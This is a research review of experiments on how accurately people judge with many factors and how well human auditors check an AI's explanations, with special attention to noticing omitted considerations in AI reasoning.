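Karelaia and Hogarth pooled 78 papers from 1954 to 2006, covering 259 judgement tasks and almost 320,000 judgements. The journal version, *Determinants of linear judgment* (2008), covers 249 tasks. They grouped the tasks by number of cues.

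| Number of cues | Tasks | Achievement (rₐ) | Knowledge (G) | Consistency (Rₛ) | Predictability (Rₑ) | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 69 | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.07 |
| Three | 90 | 0.55 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| More than three | 97 | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.08 |

People were less accurate with more than three cues than with two. The larger tasks were no less predictable and people were no less consistent in them, so the difference comes from knowledge, meaning how well people's weights matched the right ones. Knowledge was the same with two cues and three, and the lower accuracy with three went with a lower C. Knowledge fell sharply between three cues and more than three, but the difference in accuracy was not statistically significant.

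That is moderately good evidence that extra factors make people worse at weighting. But Karelaia and Hogarth were comparing different studies, and tasks with more cues differed in other ways. All 48 field studies had more than three cues. Cues also overlapped more in the larger tasks, and overlap was associated with poorer knowledge even after they controlled for the number of cues. The group with the most cues combines tasks with four cues and tasks with many more, so the table can't show whether accuracy keeps falling beyond four.

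The steady consistency is surprising because the Brunswik Society's (2025) introduction to the model lists the number of cues among the things that affect how consistently people judge, citing a 1992 review by Lee and Yates. Rₛ may be partly responsible, since it is an imperfect measure of consistency. It is lower when people use interactions between cues, even if they do so consistently, because a weighted sum can't reproduce interactions. An equation with more cues also fits any set of answers slightly better by chance, which could hide a real fall in consistency. Giving people the same case twice is a better test.

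After Karelaia and Hogarth adjusted for differences between tasks, they found that experts weighted the cues more consistently than novices but no more accurately. An experienced ethics committee member might therefore be more consistent than a new one without weighing the considerations any better. Telling people how the cues related to the outcome improved their judgements, but telling them the correct answer after each judgement had no detectable benefit. Auditors of ethical decisions seldom get either kind of feedback.

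In tasks with more than three cues, average achievement was 0.62 when people had to work out the cues for themselves and 0.46 when experimenters supplied them. An AI that gives a page of reasons is also supplying the cues, so this may be a reason to have auditors list the considerations before they read its answer. But only 27 tasks required people to work out the cues, and people who did so generally made several times as many judgements, so they may just have had more practice.

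Inconsistency makes people's judgements somewhat less accurate however many cues they have. Karelaia and Hogarth estimate that if each person were replaced by an equation that applied her own weights consistently, average achievement would rise from 0.55 to 0.64. Dawes (1972), in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, had already reported that equations modelled on judges predict better than the judges do. But these equations are weighted sums, so they can't account for interactions between cues.

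### Forty facts about a horse

The best-known experiment on extra information appears in Slovic's *Behavioral problems of adhering to a decision policy* (1973), a talk to investment researchers. Eight expert horse-race handicappers looked at a list of 88 variables, such as the weight a horse would carry and the jockey's record. Each chose the 5 he would most like to know, then the 10, the 20 and the 40. They then predicted the first five finishers in 40 past races. The CIA's *Do You Really Need More Information?* (1999) describes how they predicted each race four times, with more of their chosen variables each time.

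*Additional information*, an online chapter on decision-making, reports how well people predicted the winners of ten-horse races when given different numbers of variables. They were right 17% of the time whether they had five, ten, twenty or forty variables, compared with 10% for random guessing. Their confidence, however, rose with each increase. They expected to be right 19% of the time with five variables, 24% with ten and more than 30% with forty.

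Slovic also had the handicappers judge races a second time. According to the passage of his talk reproduced in *Study of Horse Handicappers* (Big Al, 2020), they often changed their rankings, and changed them more when they had more information. This held on all three of his measures, including how often they changed their pick for first place. Because the same people judged with little information and with a lot, this is a more direct sign of falling consistency than the pooled studies can give, though it rests on eight people.

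Although average accuracy stayed flat, three of the handicappers became less accurate with more information, two became more accurate, and three stayed about the same. The design also made a flat result more likely, because each handicapper had chosen the most useful variables first, so the later ones had less to add. An auditor can't be sure of seeing the important considerations first. In the gene case, for example, the father's misunderstanding looks like a detail about his state of mind, but it can reverse the verdict.

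Other professionals have shown the same growth in confidence. The CIA chapter, from Heuer's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), describes an experiment by Stuart Oskamp in which 32 psychologists read a case file in four instalments and answered 25 questions about the man's personality after each. Their confidence rose strongly, but their accuracy barely improved. Heuer adds that contradictory information can lower confidence, but an AI usually presents the reasons in its written justification as support for one conclusion. A longer justification may therefore reassure an auditor without making her better at judging it.

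Auditors also can't reliably report how many factors they used. In one study that Heuer describes, stock market analysts predicted the price growth of 50 securities and then explained how much weight they had given each variable. An equation fitted to their predictions described their decisions better than their own explanations did. Experts in such studies typically overestimate the influence of minor factors and underestimate how much they rely on a few major ones. One suggested explanation is that people remember having attended to every factor at some time and don't notice that they rarely consider more than one or two together. An auditor could therefore sincerely report that she had weighed eight considerations when two of them had determined her judgement.

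### Eliminating options, and the idea of overload

People faced with too much information may also change how they decide. In *Task Complexity and Contingent Processing in Decision Making* (1976), John Payne had people choose an apartment by uncovering one fact at a time, such as the rent or the noise level. With two apartments to choose from, they tended to look up the same facts about both and weigh them against each other, such as accepting a higher rent for a quieter street. With six or twelve, they first eliminated apartments that had one unacceptable feature and then compared the remaining few more carefully.

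In Payne's study, the number of apartments had a clearer effect on people's methods than the number of facts about each one. An audit usually has many considerations and few options, so this result doesn't strongly predict that auditors will start eliminating options. If they do, the order in which they apply their tests could determine the outcome. An auditor who first rules out any option that breaks a promise will reject telling the daughter before considering the treatment.

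Researchers on information overload often describe decision quality as an upside-down U, in which decisions improve as information increases, then get worse past a peak. Chewning and Harrell tested this in 1990 by asking people to judge companies' financial distress from varying numbers of cues, then estimating from each person's judgements how many cues that person had actually used. As the number of cues grew, some people used more of them and then fewer, and their decisions were of lower quality. Others showed no sign of overload, which suggests that a single curve for everyone would be misleading.

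The evidence is better for the falling side of the curve than for the rising side. The handicappers showed no rise on average, and lens-model achievement was highest with two cues. The theory is also hard to refute if researchers can't specify in advance where the peak will be, since a rise, a plateau and a fall could each be part of the same curve. Amount is also a crude way to describe information, because learning about the father's misunderstanding could help the auditor correct a wrong verdict, while learning what his daughter does for a living probably only adds to the auditor's reading.

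Negotiation research provides a larger test. More issues give negotiators more chances to trade one thing for another, but also more to keep track of. In *Expanding the pie or spoiling the cake?*, Warsitzka, Zhang and colleagues (2023) therefore predicted that agreements would improve up to some number of issues and then deteriorate. They combined studies covering 38,063 negotiations and found that the number of issues had no significant effect on the two sides' joint gains up to three issues, and a negative effect beyond that. It had no effect on how often negotiations broke down.

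### Negotiating a lease with an AI

*From Overload to Convergence* (Parmar and Silpasuwanchai, 2026) varied the number of issues in a negotiation between a person and an AI. Each of 32 participants played a tenant negotiating a lease with GPT-4, now an old model, as the landlord. Participants completed four negotiations without help, covering one, three, five and seven issues such as the rent, the deposit and the rules on pets. They then repeated all four with a visual aid. Each issue had seven possible settlements worth different numbers of points. Tenants always saw their own points but never the landlord's.

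The aid was a grid with a bar underneath. The grid showed every possible settlement of every issue, and coloured green those that were good for the tenant and that the landlord seemed likely to accept. The program started by treating all seven settlements of an issue as equally likely to be acceptable. Each time the AI made an offer, the program raised the probability of that settlement, raised the probability of neighbouring settlements by less, and lowered the probability of settlements outside the range the AI had been offering. The bar showed how close the two sides were to a deal and whom the deal favoured.

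Parmar and Silpasuwanchai measured a tenant's payoff as a percentage of the most the tenant could have won. The table gives the change in average payoff at each step, in standard deviations.

| Increase in issues | Without the aid | With the aid |
|---|---|---|
| One to three | +0.67 | +0.19 |
| Three to five | −1.12 | −0.18 |
| Five to seven | −0.97 | −0.23 |

Without the aid, the rise from one issue to three was not quite statistically significant, but the falls from three to five and from five to seven were large and significant. With the aid, none of the changes was significant. The aid also brought agreements closer to deals in which neither side could gain without the other losing. The improvement was 0.09 points with one issue, 5.5 with three, 8.9 with five and 12.4 with seven.

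Parmar and Silpasuwanchai describe the unaided result as a plateau followed by a cliff. But payoffs fell about as much from five issues to seven as from three to five, so a steady decline starting somewhere after three fits the data equally well. The agreement with Warsitzka and colleagues makes the turning point more believable. The turning point is also close to the limit of about four variables found in the laboratory. That may be partly a coincidence, because a tenant could deal with the issues one at a time, settling the pet policy before turning to the deposit.

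The lease experiment has weaknesses besides its small sample. Each negotiation stopped after 15 rounds or 15 minutes, however many issues it had, and unaided tenants with seven issues typically converged on a deal only in rounds 12 to 15. Some may have accepted poor terms because they were running out of rounds. The aided negotiation always came second, so practice could explain part of the aid's benefit. The paper is also inconsistent on whether the aid shortened or lengthened the conversations.

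An ethical audit would differ from the lease experiment in two more ways. All the issues in the lease carried equal weight, so tenants never had to judge how much each one mattered, which is the knowledge that got worse in the lens-model studies. The points for each issue were also added together, so the rent didn't affect the value of keeping a dog. The experiment therefore tests how well people keep track of many things at once while guessing an opponent's preferences. An auditor with eight interacting considerations would have a different and perhaps harder job, though with no opponent and usually more time.

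*How cognitive issue bracketing affects interdependent decision-making in negotiations (2022)* suggests why extra issues make decisions worse. In four experiments with 815 people, negotiators who faced more issues divided them into more small groups. This separated issues that they should have traded against each other, which made their agreements worse. An auditor might similarly file the refusal under "consent" and the misunderstanding under "communication", then assess each separately. But grouping can also help. According to *Structuring success*, negotiators with many issues did better when an agenda sorted the issues into packages than when they handled them all at once.

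### Judges with long lists of factors

American judges consider between six and thirteen factors, depending on the court, when they decide whether one company's trademark is likely to confuse another company's customers. These include the similarity of the marks, the similarity of the goods, and whether the defendant meant to cause confusion. Barton Beebe studied 331 federal court opinions for *An Empirical Study of the Multifactor Tests for Trademark Infringement* (2006) and found that a few factors largely settled the outcome. Judges also tended to find that the remaining factors supported the same outcome.

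In a real dispute, at least some of the factors would probably conflict. When they all favor the same side, the judge may have reached a conclusion first and interpreted the other factors in light of it. For the same reason, auditors might be right to suspect an AI's justification or an audit report in which every factor supports the conclusion. Beebe studied written opinions, which are themselves justifications, so his study can't show exactly how the judges reached their decisions. It also can't show that they decided wrongly, because there is no independent way to determine the correct outcome of a trademark case.

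English law requires courts deciding on bail to consider matters such as the seriousness of the charge, the defendant's record and the strength of the evidence. For *Psychological Models of Professional Decision Making* (2003), Mandeep Dhami observed several hundred bail hearings in two London courts and compared two models of the judges' decisions. A short series of yes-or-no checks predicted the decisions better than a weighted sum of many factors. In one of the courts, the checks were whether the prosecution had opposed bail or asked for conditions, whether an earlier court had been restrictive, and whether the police had been restrictive. The model predicted a restrictive decision if any answer was yes, and unconditional bail otherwise.

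All three checks concern what somebody else had already asked for or decided. The courts may have been relying sensibly on people who had looked at the case more closely, or repeating earlier mistakes. Dhami's data show how well the checks predicted the courts' decisions, not whether those decisions were right. An auditor who relied mainly on the AI's recommendation would be using a similar rule, and her audit would add almost nothing.

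### When a few factors are enough

A judgement based on only a few factors can be sound. In *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way* (1996), Gerd Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein tested a rule called take-the-best on the question of which of two German cities is larger. The rule starts with the cue that is most often right, such as whether a city is the national capital. If that cue separates the two cities, the rule gives an answer and stops. Otherwise it moves on to the next-best cue. In computer simulations, take-the-best was about as accurate as methods that combined all the cues, including multiple regression, and it used fewer of them.

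Arithmetic explains part of this success. If the cues have weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1, the first outweighs the other three together, so a person who stops after the first cue gets the same answer as one who adds everything up. With weights of 5, 4 and 3, the two answers may differ, because the second and third cues together can outweigh the first. Real-world cues also overlap, so later ones often repeat information from the first.

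Karelaia and Hogarth's results suggest that people don't easily exploit this. Average achievement was 0.66 in tasks where all cues had equal weight, but only 0.51 in tasks where each cue outweighed all the smaller ones combined, even though take-the-best suits those tasks perfectly. They conclude that relying on one or a few cues takes some expertise, because a person has to know which cues to rely on.

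With the made-up weights in the gene case, the father's refusal is the weightiest consideration before any interactions, at 5. Following the weightiest consideration then gives the same verdict as the full sum, which is not to tell the daughter. After both interactions, the refusal falls to 2 and the preventable harm rises to 7, and both methods give the verdict to tell her. An auditor who had learned from simpler cases always to put a refusal first would get this case wrong. Following the weightiest consideration also gives the wrong verdict if only the treatability of the disease applies, because the harm is weightiest at 7 but the considerations against telling her add up to 8.

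A simple rule can save an auditor from adding up the considerations, but only after she has worked out how they affect one another. The rule may also be unsuitable even when it gives the right verdict. Someone guessing the size of a city needs only the answer, but a hospital may want its auditor to confirm that the AI considered the daughter's pregnancy, whether or not it changed the outcome.

In *On Making the Right Choice* (2006), Ap Dijksterhuis and colleagues proposed a different way of coping, which is to stop consciously thinking about the problem. Their participants read about four cars, each with either 4 or 12 attributes. Some then thought about the choice for four minutes while others solved anagrams. With 12 attributes, those who solved anagrams chose the best car more often, and the researchers concluded that unconscious thought suits complex choices. Mark Nieuwenstein and colleagues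 (2015) repeated this type of experiment with 399 people and found no such advantage. They also pooled the earlier studies and found that the positive results came mainly from small samples, which are more likely to produce large effects by chance. Even if the effect were real, it might not extend to the gene case, because the best car was the one with the most good attributes, and no attribute changed the value of another.

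## Do people check an AI's decision less well when it rests on more factors?

The handicappers and negotiators were making their own decisions. Auditing an AI's decision might be easier, because the AI has already given its reasons. Since about 2018, researchers have tested how well people check a computer's recommendation as its explanation gets more complicated. The early experiments are dated as studies of AI, because they used hand-written rules and a pricing formula, but they controlled very carefully what people had to check.

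### Meals and medicines for aliens

Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, asked people to check recommendations of food or medicine for aliens. Each participant saw some facts about an alien, a set of rules for what it needed, and a recommendation, and had to say whether the recommendation followed from the rules. Because the aliens were fictional, participants couldn't rely on what they already knew about food or medicine. The rules might be, for example, that an alien is sad on rainy weekends and wants vegetables when it is sad. "Sad" is then a newly defined concept, and the participant has to work out whether it applies before checking a recommendation of vegetables.

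Much the same team added two tasks in a second study, *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019). People also predicted the recommendation from the rules, and judged whether changing one fact about the alien would make a good recommendation bad or a bad one good. Both studies varied the number of lines in the rules (from two to ten), the number of newly defined concepts (from one to five) and how often the same terms recurred. The table shows how much longer people who answered correctly took with each addition, with the range across the food and medicine versions.

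| Addition to the rules | Narayanan and colleagues | Lage and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| One new concept | 4.6 to 8.4 seconds | about 6 seconds |
| One more line | 3.3 to 3.8 seconds | about 1 second |
| One more repetition of a term | 2.1 to 2.4 seconds | 0.9 to 1.9 seconds (not significant) |

Across the full range tested in the 2019 study, four new concepts added about 20 seconds and eight extra lines added about 10, so each concept added roughly four times as much time as each line. Participants had to use every new concept to reach the answer, but they could skim the lines for the one that applied. In the earlier study, however, eight extra lines took people about as long as four extra concepts.

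Participants answered 8 to 15 seconds faster when the rules spelled out a condition each time than when the rules defined a short name for it and then used the name. Short names help people who already know what they stand for, but these participants had to look each one up. An AI that condenses several facts into a phrase like "family considerations" may similarly shorten its explanation without reducing the auditor's work.

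Accuracy changed much less clearly than time. Lage and colleagues found no significant effect of length, new concepts or repetition. In the 2018 study, accuracy fell with more lines. It rose somewhat with more new concepts, perhaps because harder rules made people think more carefully. The size of the fall is uncertain because it depends on how the coefficients are read. The paper describes them as coming from a logistic regression, which would mean a loss of about two percentage points between two lines and ten. A loss that small is very unlikely to have been significant in samples of 88 and 73 people. If the coefficients are instead changes in the proportion of correct answers, the loss was between 9 and 14 percentage points.

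In both studies the researchers told participants to put accuracy first and speed second. A person with those instructions can keep checking until she is sure, so a harder case takes her longer instead of causing mistakes. Lage and colleagues expect that under a time limit, harder cases would lead to more errors. Suppose an annotator has a minute for each case, a simple explanation takes her 40 seconds, and each new concept adds 6. With four more concepts she needs 64 seconds and has to answer before she has finished. Paying her per case could have much the same effect, since she earns less per hour if she takes her time.

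The team's pilot studies offer some support. People were much less accurate when they had to answer quickly or within a time limit, because they preferred a hasty answer to none. But the paper doesn't compare simple and complex explanations under time pressure, so the pilots don't show whether haste causes more errors when a decision rests on more factors.

Participants were least accurate on questions about the effect of changing one fact, even though they spent longer on these than on predicting the recommendation. An auditor faces a similar question when she considers whether the AI's advice would still be right if the father understood his test. The type of question affected participants' accuracy more clearly than the number of lines or concepts they had to read. The study may overestimate how well people check, because it kept only 367 of 900 recruits, mainly by excluding those who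 failed the practice questions.

### The price of a third bathroom

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a formula. The formula used either two features, floor area and number of bathrooms, or eight, including the maintenance fee and the distance to the subway. Some participants saw the formula itself, while others saw only its answers. Everyone saw all eight facts about each apartment, and the two formulas gave the same rounded price for almost every apartment, so the groups differed only in how the researchers presented the formula.

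In the first two experiments, participants guessed what the formula would predict, then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate. The last apartment was invented and had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The two-feature formula counted $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each of 726 square feet, then subtracted a fixed $260,000, for a total of $1,516,000. It added the same amount for every bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, but a third bathroom is worth little to someone with one bedroom, so a careful participant should have estimated a much lower price. Because the apartment had no real price, the researchers measured how far participants' estimates were from the formula's prediction.

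The table shows the effect of the number of features separately from the effect of seeing the formula. F is the ratio of the variation between groups to the variation expected by chance, so a value near 1 means no detectable effect. p is the probability of a difference at least that large if there were no effect.

| Task | Experiment | Two features or eight | Formula shown or hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
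| Predicting the formula's answer | 1 | F = 119.5, p < 0.001 | F = 12.6, p < 0.001 |
| Predicting the formula's answer | 2 | F = 75.5, p < 0.001 | F = 7.5, p = 0.006 |
| Correcting the three-bathroom price | 1 | F = 1.1, p = 0.29 | F = 8.8, p = 0.003 |
| Correcting the three-bathroom price | 2 | F = 4.1, p = 0.045 | F = 17.5, p < 0.001 |
| Correcting the three-bathroom price | 3 | F = 10.3, p = 0.001 | F = 0.04, p = 0.84 |

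The number of features strongly affected how well people could predict the formula's answers. They did best when they could see a formula with two features. With eight features, people who saw the formula predicted its answers worse than people who saw only the answers. Those who saw the eight-feature formula also gave the least accurate price estimates of any group that had a formula. The researchers hadn't planned these comparisons, but the pattern appeared in both experiments. It is the best evidence here that a complete explanation with many factors can leave people worse off than no explanation.

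The evidence on correcting the mistake is weaker. In the first two experiments, people who saw the formula corrected its inflated price less than people who didn't. The number of features had no detectable effect in the first experiment, a borderline one in the second and a clear one in the third, but the F tests used don't show which group did better. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues concluded that the number of features had no strong effect on whether people caught mistakes, though the third experiment makes that conclusion less secure.

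They suggest two reasons why seeing the formula could make people worse at correcting it. The numbers on the screen may have distracted them from the apartment's odd layout. People who could see the formula were also better at predicting its inflated price, at least when it had only two features, and they may have stayed close to that price because they had just entered it themselves. In the third experiment, participants instead saw an estimate they had made before they knew about the formula, and the disadvantage of seeing the formula disappeared.

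The fourth experiment tested the first reason with 800 people and the two-feature formula, without the guessing step. Some participants saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, people again corrected the inflated price less if they saw the formula, for two apartments with three bathrooms and one bedroom. With the warning, seeing the formula made no significant difference (p = 0.996 for one apartment and 0.10 for the other), and people generally moved further from the inflated price.

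The warning probably worked because it identified the two facts that people had to consider together, so they no longer had to find the interaction among the other numbers. Even a formula with only two features caused the problem, so "distraction" may describe it better than the researchers' term, "information overload". A hospital's AI could likewise warn an auditor that the father's refusal doesn't fit with what he was told about the test. But somebody has to notice the interaction before writing such a warning.

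### Options for a drone

In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people oversaw a simulated delivery drone. When the drone got into trouble, for example because of strong wind or a failed camera, participants had seven seconds to choose an action such as flying higher or landing. An AI left six, four, two or one of the actions available, and in the nine scored rounds these always included the one that would save the drone. Participants with one available action did best, since that action was the correct one. Accuracy did not differ significantly between those with two, four and six.

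A fuller account of the same experiment, *Give Me a Choice* (2024), shows that accuracy tended to fall as the number of actions rose, though not significantly overall. In the first round, people with six actions were about 15 percentage points less accurate than people with two. By the ninth round the gap had almost closed, so practice may have helped. Guessing would be right half the time with two actions but only one time in six with six, so similar accuracy took more skill with six.

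The experiment varied the number of actions open to the AI, not the number of considerations. Everyone saw the same readings, such as the battery level, the wind speed and the distance to the nearest obstacle, so the result doesn't establish that people cope well with complicated decisions under time pressure. An overseer can often dismiss an extra action at a glance, but an extra consideration can change the merits of every action. In the gene case, learning that the disease is treatable affects the case for telling the daughter, for keeping silent and for asking the father again.

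### Long reasoning from language models

Language models now often write out their reasoning in dozens of steps or more, which gives an auditor far more to read than a few rules about aliens. In *When the Chain Breaks*, Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026) asked nine experienced users to find the errors in an example and explain their causes. Several complained that the reasoning was too long and had no summary, and four had trouble connecting conclusions to their premises. The second problem resembles the auditor's difficulty with interactions, because a step can depend on several others that are far apart in the text.

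Chen and colleagues built a tool that draws these connections and marks suspected errors. Sixteen other people tried it and gave it an average of 6.25 out of 7 for helping them locate wrong steps. But the researchers didn't measure how many errors these people found or compare them with people who read plain text, so the rating is mostly evidence that users liked the tool. In a separate test, its automatic checker caught about 80% of the errors, but only about 31% of its warnings were correct, so a person still has to judge every warning. One participant also found the diagram unreadable once many lines crossed, so diagrams of cases with many interacting considerations could be hard to read too.

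*Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Schröppel, 2026) did measure accuracy. Eighty people each judged four solutions to mathematical word problems. Llama 3.3, now an old model, wrote the solutions, and two of the four were wrong. Thirty-seven of the people read reasoning written as self-contained steps, each of which restated the facts it needed and linked to the steps it depended on. The other 43 read ordinary step-by-step reasoning, which was about a third as long.

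| | Self-contained steps | Ordinary reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of use (out of 7) | 6.1 | 5.7 |
| Usefulness (out of 7) | 5.8 | 5.4 |
| Solutions judged correctly | 62% | 68% |
| People who caught at least one wrong solution | 13 of 37 | 24 of 43 |

The differences in ease and usefulness were statistically significant, but the difference in accuracy wasn't. Given the margins of error, the self-contained format could have changed accuracy by anything from a gain of about 5 points to a loss of about 17. It probably didn't help much, and judging by the last row, readers may have approved more wrong solutions because the reasoning looked clear. So when auditors report that an explanation is easy to check, that is poor evidence that they check it well.

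Schröppel suggests that the extra length may have cancelled out the benefits of the layout. The experiment changed length and layout together, so it can't test this explanation. A useful follow-up would compare the two layouts at the same length, then vary the number of steps within each.

### An experiment nobody seems to have run

All these tasks concerned food, medicine, apartments, drones or arithmetic. No published study appears to run the same kind of test with moral considerations. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) comes fairly close, because its 31 human participants chose from either two or four responses to moral dilemmas. But the two extra responses, which were compromises and other alternatives, added options rather than considerations. The experiment also recorded which response most people preferred, which doesn't show whether anyone would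 have caught a flaw in an AI's reasoning.

Even outside ethics, researchers are still asking for basic evidence. *Overlooked and Underutilized* (2026), which covers explanations that show people typical examples from a dataset, calls for experiments on how an explanation's size affects people's performance and response time. *CoAX* (2026) used a computer model of human reasoning to predict how complexity affects understanding, but left testing those predictions on people to future work. In its simulations, the number of features the simulated reader attended to had no consistent effect on accuracy.

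The alien experiments are a reasonable guide to the point-by-point check in an ethical audit, because that check is much like comparing a meal with a list of rules. If an auditor has enough time, extra points to check will probably slow her down more than they mislead her. The apartment experiments are closer to checking the weighing, since people had to see that the value of a bathroom depends on the number of bedrooms. But they needed to connect only two facts, and the formula just added up its features, whether it had two or eight. In the gene case, the auditor also has to decide how much an uninformed refusal should count, and she can't check that against data such as past sales.

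The alien rules were also complete, so participants did not have to check for missing ones. This made the task much easier than a real audit, because both people and models find missing steps the hardest flaw to detect in AI reasoning (*Critical or Compliant?*, 2025).

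## Do people notice when an AI leaves a consideration out?

An auditor can't find an omission just by checking the AI's statements one at a time. If the hospital AI's page doesn't mention the father's misunderstanding, she has to think of the possibility herself, look for evidence of it, and check that the AI didn't cover the point in other words. She may not think of the possibility at all, and never realise that she missed it.

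An omission is a flaw only if the missing consideration matters to the decision, so the auditor also has to judge whether it does. Every analysis leaves out many irrelevant facts, such as the weather or the doctor's age.

People who build automatic checkers have the same difficulty. According to *COVERAGE-TRACE* (2026), a paper on missing facts in AI summaries, an omitted fact, unlike an invented claim, gives a checker no text to verify.

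### Eight hundred readers and one missing step

The most relevant experiment is *Critical or Compliant?*, which Park, Deng and colleagues first posted in November 2025. They used 400 moral situations, each with a picture and a short description, from a collection that labels each one acceptable or unacceptable. An AI model wrote step-by-step reasoning about each situation, and the researchers screened the reasoning with a second model and two human annotators. They left some of the reasoning unaltered and added one error to the rest. For an omission, they deleted a step that the verdict depended on and edited the remaining text so that it still read smoothly. For a contradiction, they reversed a claim so that it conflicted with the other steps. For a hallucination, they added a plausible detail that appeared in neither the picture nor the description.

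The researchers recruited 800 Americans through Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Each person saw one situation with its reasoning and verdict and said whether the reasoning contained "a factual or logical error". The verdict matched the collection's label in half the cases and was the opposite in the other half. The table shows how often people reported an error and their sensitivity (d′) to each kind.

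| Reasoning | Flagged overall | d′ | Flagged when the verdict matched the label | Flagged when it didn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 15.5% | – | 4% | 27% |
| Omission | 39.4% | 0.75 | 31% | 48% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 1.5 | 55% | 82% |
| Hallucination | 66.3% | 1.4 | 51% | 78% |

People noticed some omissions, but they distinguished omissions from clean reasoning only about half as well as they distinguished the other two errors. Each person judged a single case, so these d′ values describe the group as a whole, not individual readers.

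People were much worse at telling reasoning with an omission from clean reasoning when the AI's verdict didn't match the label. They flagged more omissions, but their false alarms rose even more steeply, so d′ for omissions fell from about 1.25 to 0.56. (The first figure is rough because it depends on the few people who flagged clean reasoning.) Many participants seem to have taken a verdict they disliked as a sign of bad reasoning. Some of their false alarms may have been sensible, since reasoning that leads to a wrong verdict probably has something wrong with it, even if it contains none of the three planted errors.

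An auditor may be more easily misled when she agrees with the AI. Participants caught fewer than a third of the omissions when the verdict matched the label. On a seven-point scale, people who missed an error rated their trust in the model at 3.12, close to the 3.23 given by people who read reasoning without errors. Those who caught an error rated it at 1.99. In 27.5% of the omission cases, the participant missed the error and also reported high agreement or trust. That is about twice the rate for the other errors, although an appendix to the paper gives higher figures for omissions without explaining the difference.

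Park and colleagues also varied how confident the reasoning sounded, using words such as "might" or "definitely". People flagged an error in 50.4% of hedged explanations, 47.0% of neutral ones and 40.5% of confident ones, but their agreement and trust hardly changed. All three rates are below the average for flawed reasoning, so they must include explanations without errors too. Confident wording may therefore have led people to raise fewer false alarms as well as catch fewer real errors, and we can't tell from the overall rates whether it made them worse at telling flawed explanations from sound ones. The effect was largest for omissions, which suggests that confident wording made people miss at least some real errors.

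The question's wording may have made omissions look harder to find than they are. A missing step isn't obviously a factual or logical error, so a careful reader could notice the gap and still answer no. The researchers acknowledge that other readers may have filled in the step themselves because it seemed too obvious to mention. When the researchers tried three wordings on an AI judge, the results varied enormously.

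| What the AI judge had to look for | Omissions flagged | Clean reasoning flagged | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A factual or logical error | 31% | 20% | 0.35 |
| Any of three error types, with definitions | 79% | 20% | 1.65 |
| The same, with special attention to missing premises | 90% | 50% | 1.28 |

Defining the errors made the judge much better at finding omissions. When told to look for missing premises, it caught a few more but also flagged about half of the clean explanations. The human participants answered only the first question, which didn't define omissions, so 39.4% may be well below what auditors would achieve with a definition.

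The paper also describes omissions as the most common error in the reasoning that models normally produce, but the evidence for this is weaker than it looks. An AI judge counted the errors, and it found some kind of error in 23% of the explanations by GPT-5.2, one of the six models tested. With the same instructions, it also flagged 20% of clean explanations, so most of the 23% could be false alarms.

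Park and colleagues planted a single error in each flawed explanation and didn't vary the number of considerations in a situation. Omissions are presumably harder to notice when there are more considerations, because the auditor has more to think of and more text to search for the missing point. But this experiment can't confirm that, or show how quickly accuracy would fall.

### Doctors and missing facts

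Trained people working in their own field may not find omissions any harder to notice than other errors. In *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply that they could edit before sending. Four of the replies contained planted errors. According to a summary by epocrates, a medical reference service, 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians failed to deal adequately with the errors.

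Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) report in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* that these physicians caught about a quarter to a third of the omissions and about the same share of the objective errors. Perhaps physicians can see gaps more easily because they have a good idea of what a reply about chest pain should contain. But four errors are too few to establish that omissions and objective errors are equally hard to find, and the physicians did badly at both.

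People detected omissions somewhat better in other medical studies. Fox and colleagues cite one study in which clinicians found 50.4% of omissions with the source document beside them, and another in which radiologists found between 42% and 92% of missing words. A missing word often leaves a broken sentence, so it is much easier to find than a missing consideration.

AI software now drafts notes from recorded consultations, and in three published audits, omissions made up between 54% and 86% of the errors in such notes. Fox and colleagues tested whether AI judges could catch omissions. They built pairs of notes that were identical except for one planted error, and counted how often a judge gave the flawed note the lower score, which would happen 50% of the time by guessing. Judges did so in 79% to 94% of pairs when the flawed note contained added or altered material, but in only 50% to 63%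 when a fact was missing.

Rewording the instructions or taking several votes didn't help much. The judges improved when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. Even then, the two methods that did this caught only 25% and 37% of the omissions, and wrongly flagged 3% and 6% of sound notes. They did worst when the note still mentioned the missing fact in passing elsewhere. In one test, one such method caught none of the 33 omissions where the note restated the fact under another heading. An ethical analysis could have the same fault if it referred once to "the father, who thinks only sons are at risk" and never considered how that belief bears on his refusal.

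Language models are poor at finding gaps even in the much simpler task of identifying what someone has removed from a document. *AbsenceBench* (2025) found that they do worse when fewer pieces are missing and substantially better when placeholders mark the gaps. An auditor might likewise notice an empty box labelled "what the patient understood" more easily than she would notice that the heading was missing altogether, but someone has to think of the heading first.

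### Twenty-three points per case

A transcript contains every fact that a clinical note could record. An ethics auditor has no equivalent source, because a case file doesn't mark which facts matter. The nearest substitute is a list experts have written in advance, such as a MoReBench rubric. Zhu and Lazar say these rubrics have 10 to 30 criteria each, but the benchmark's own paper, *MoReBench* (2025), gives a range of 20 to 49 and an average of 23.

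Fifty-three people with expertise in moral philosophy wrote the lists, and about two-thirds of them had a doctorate. Each criterion had to cover a single aspect of a good answer and not overlap with the others. The writer weighted each criterion from −3 (would badly damage an answer) to +3 (critically important). A second expert then reviewed the list and could change or add criteria, and the research team checked the result.

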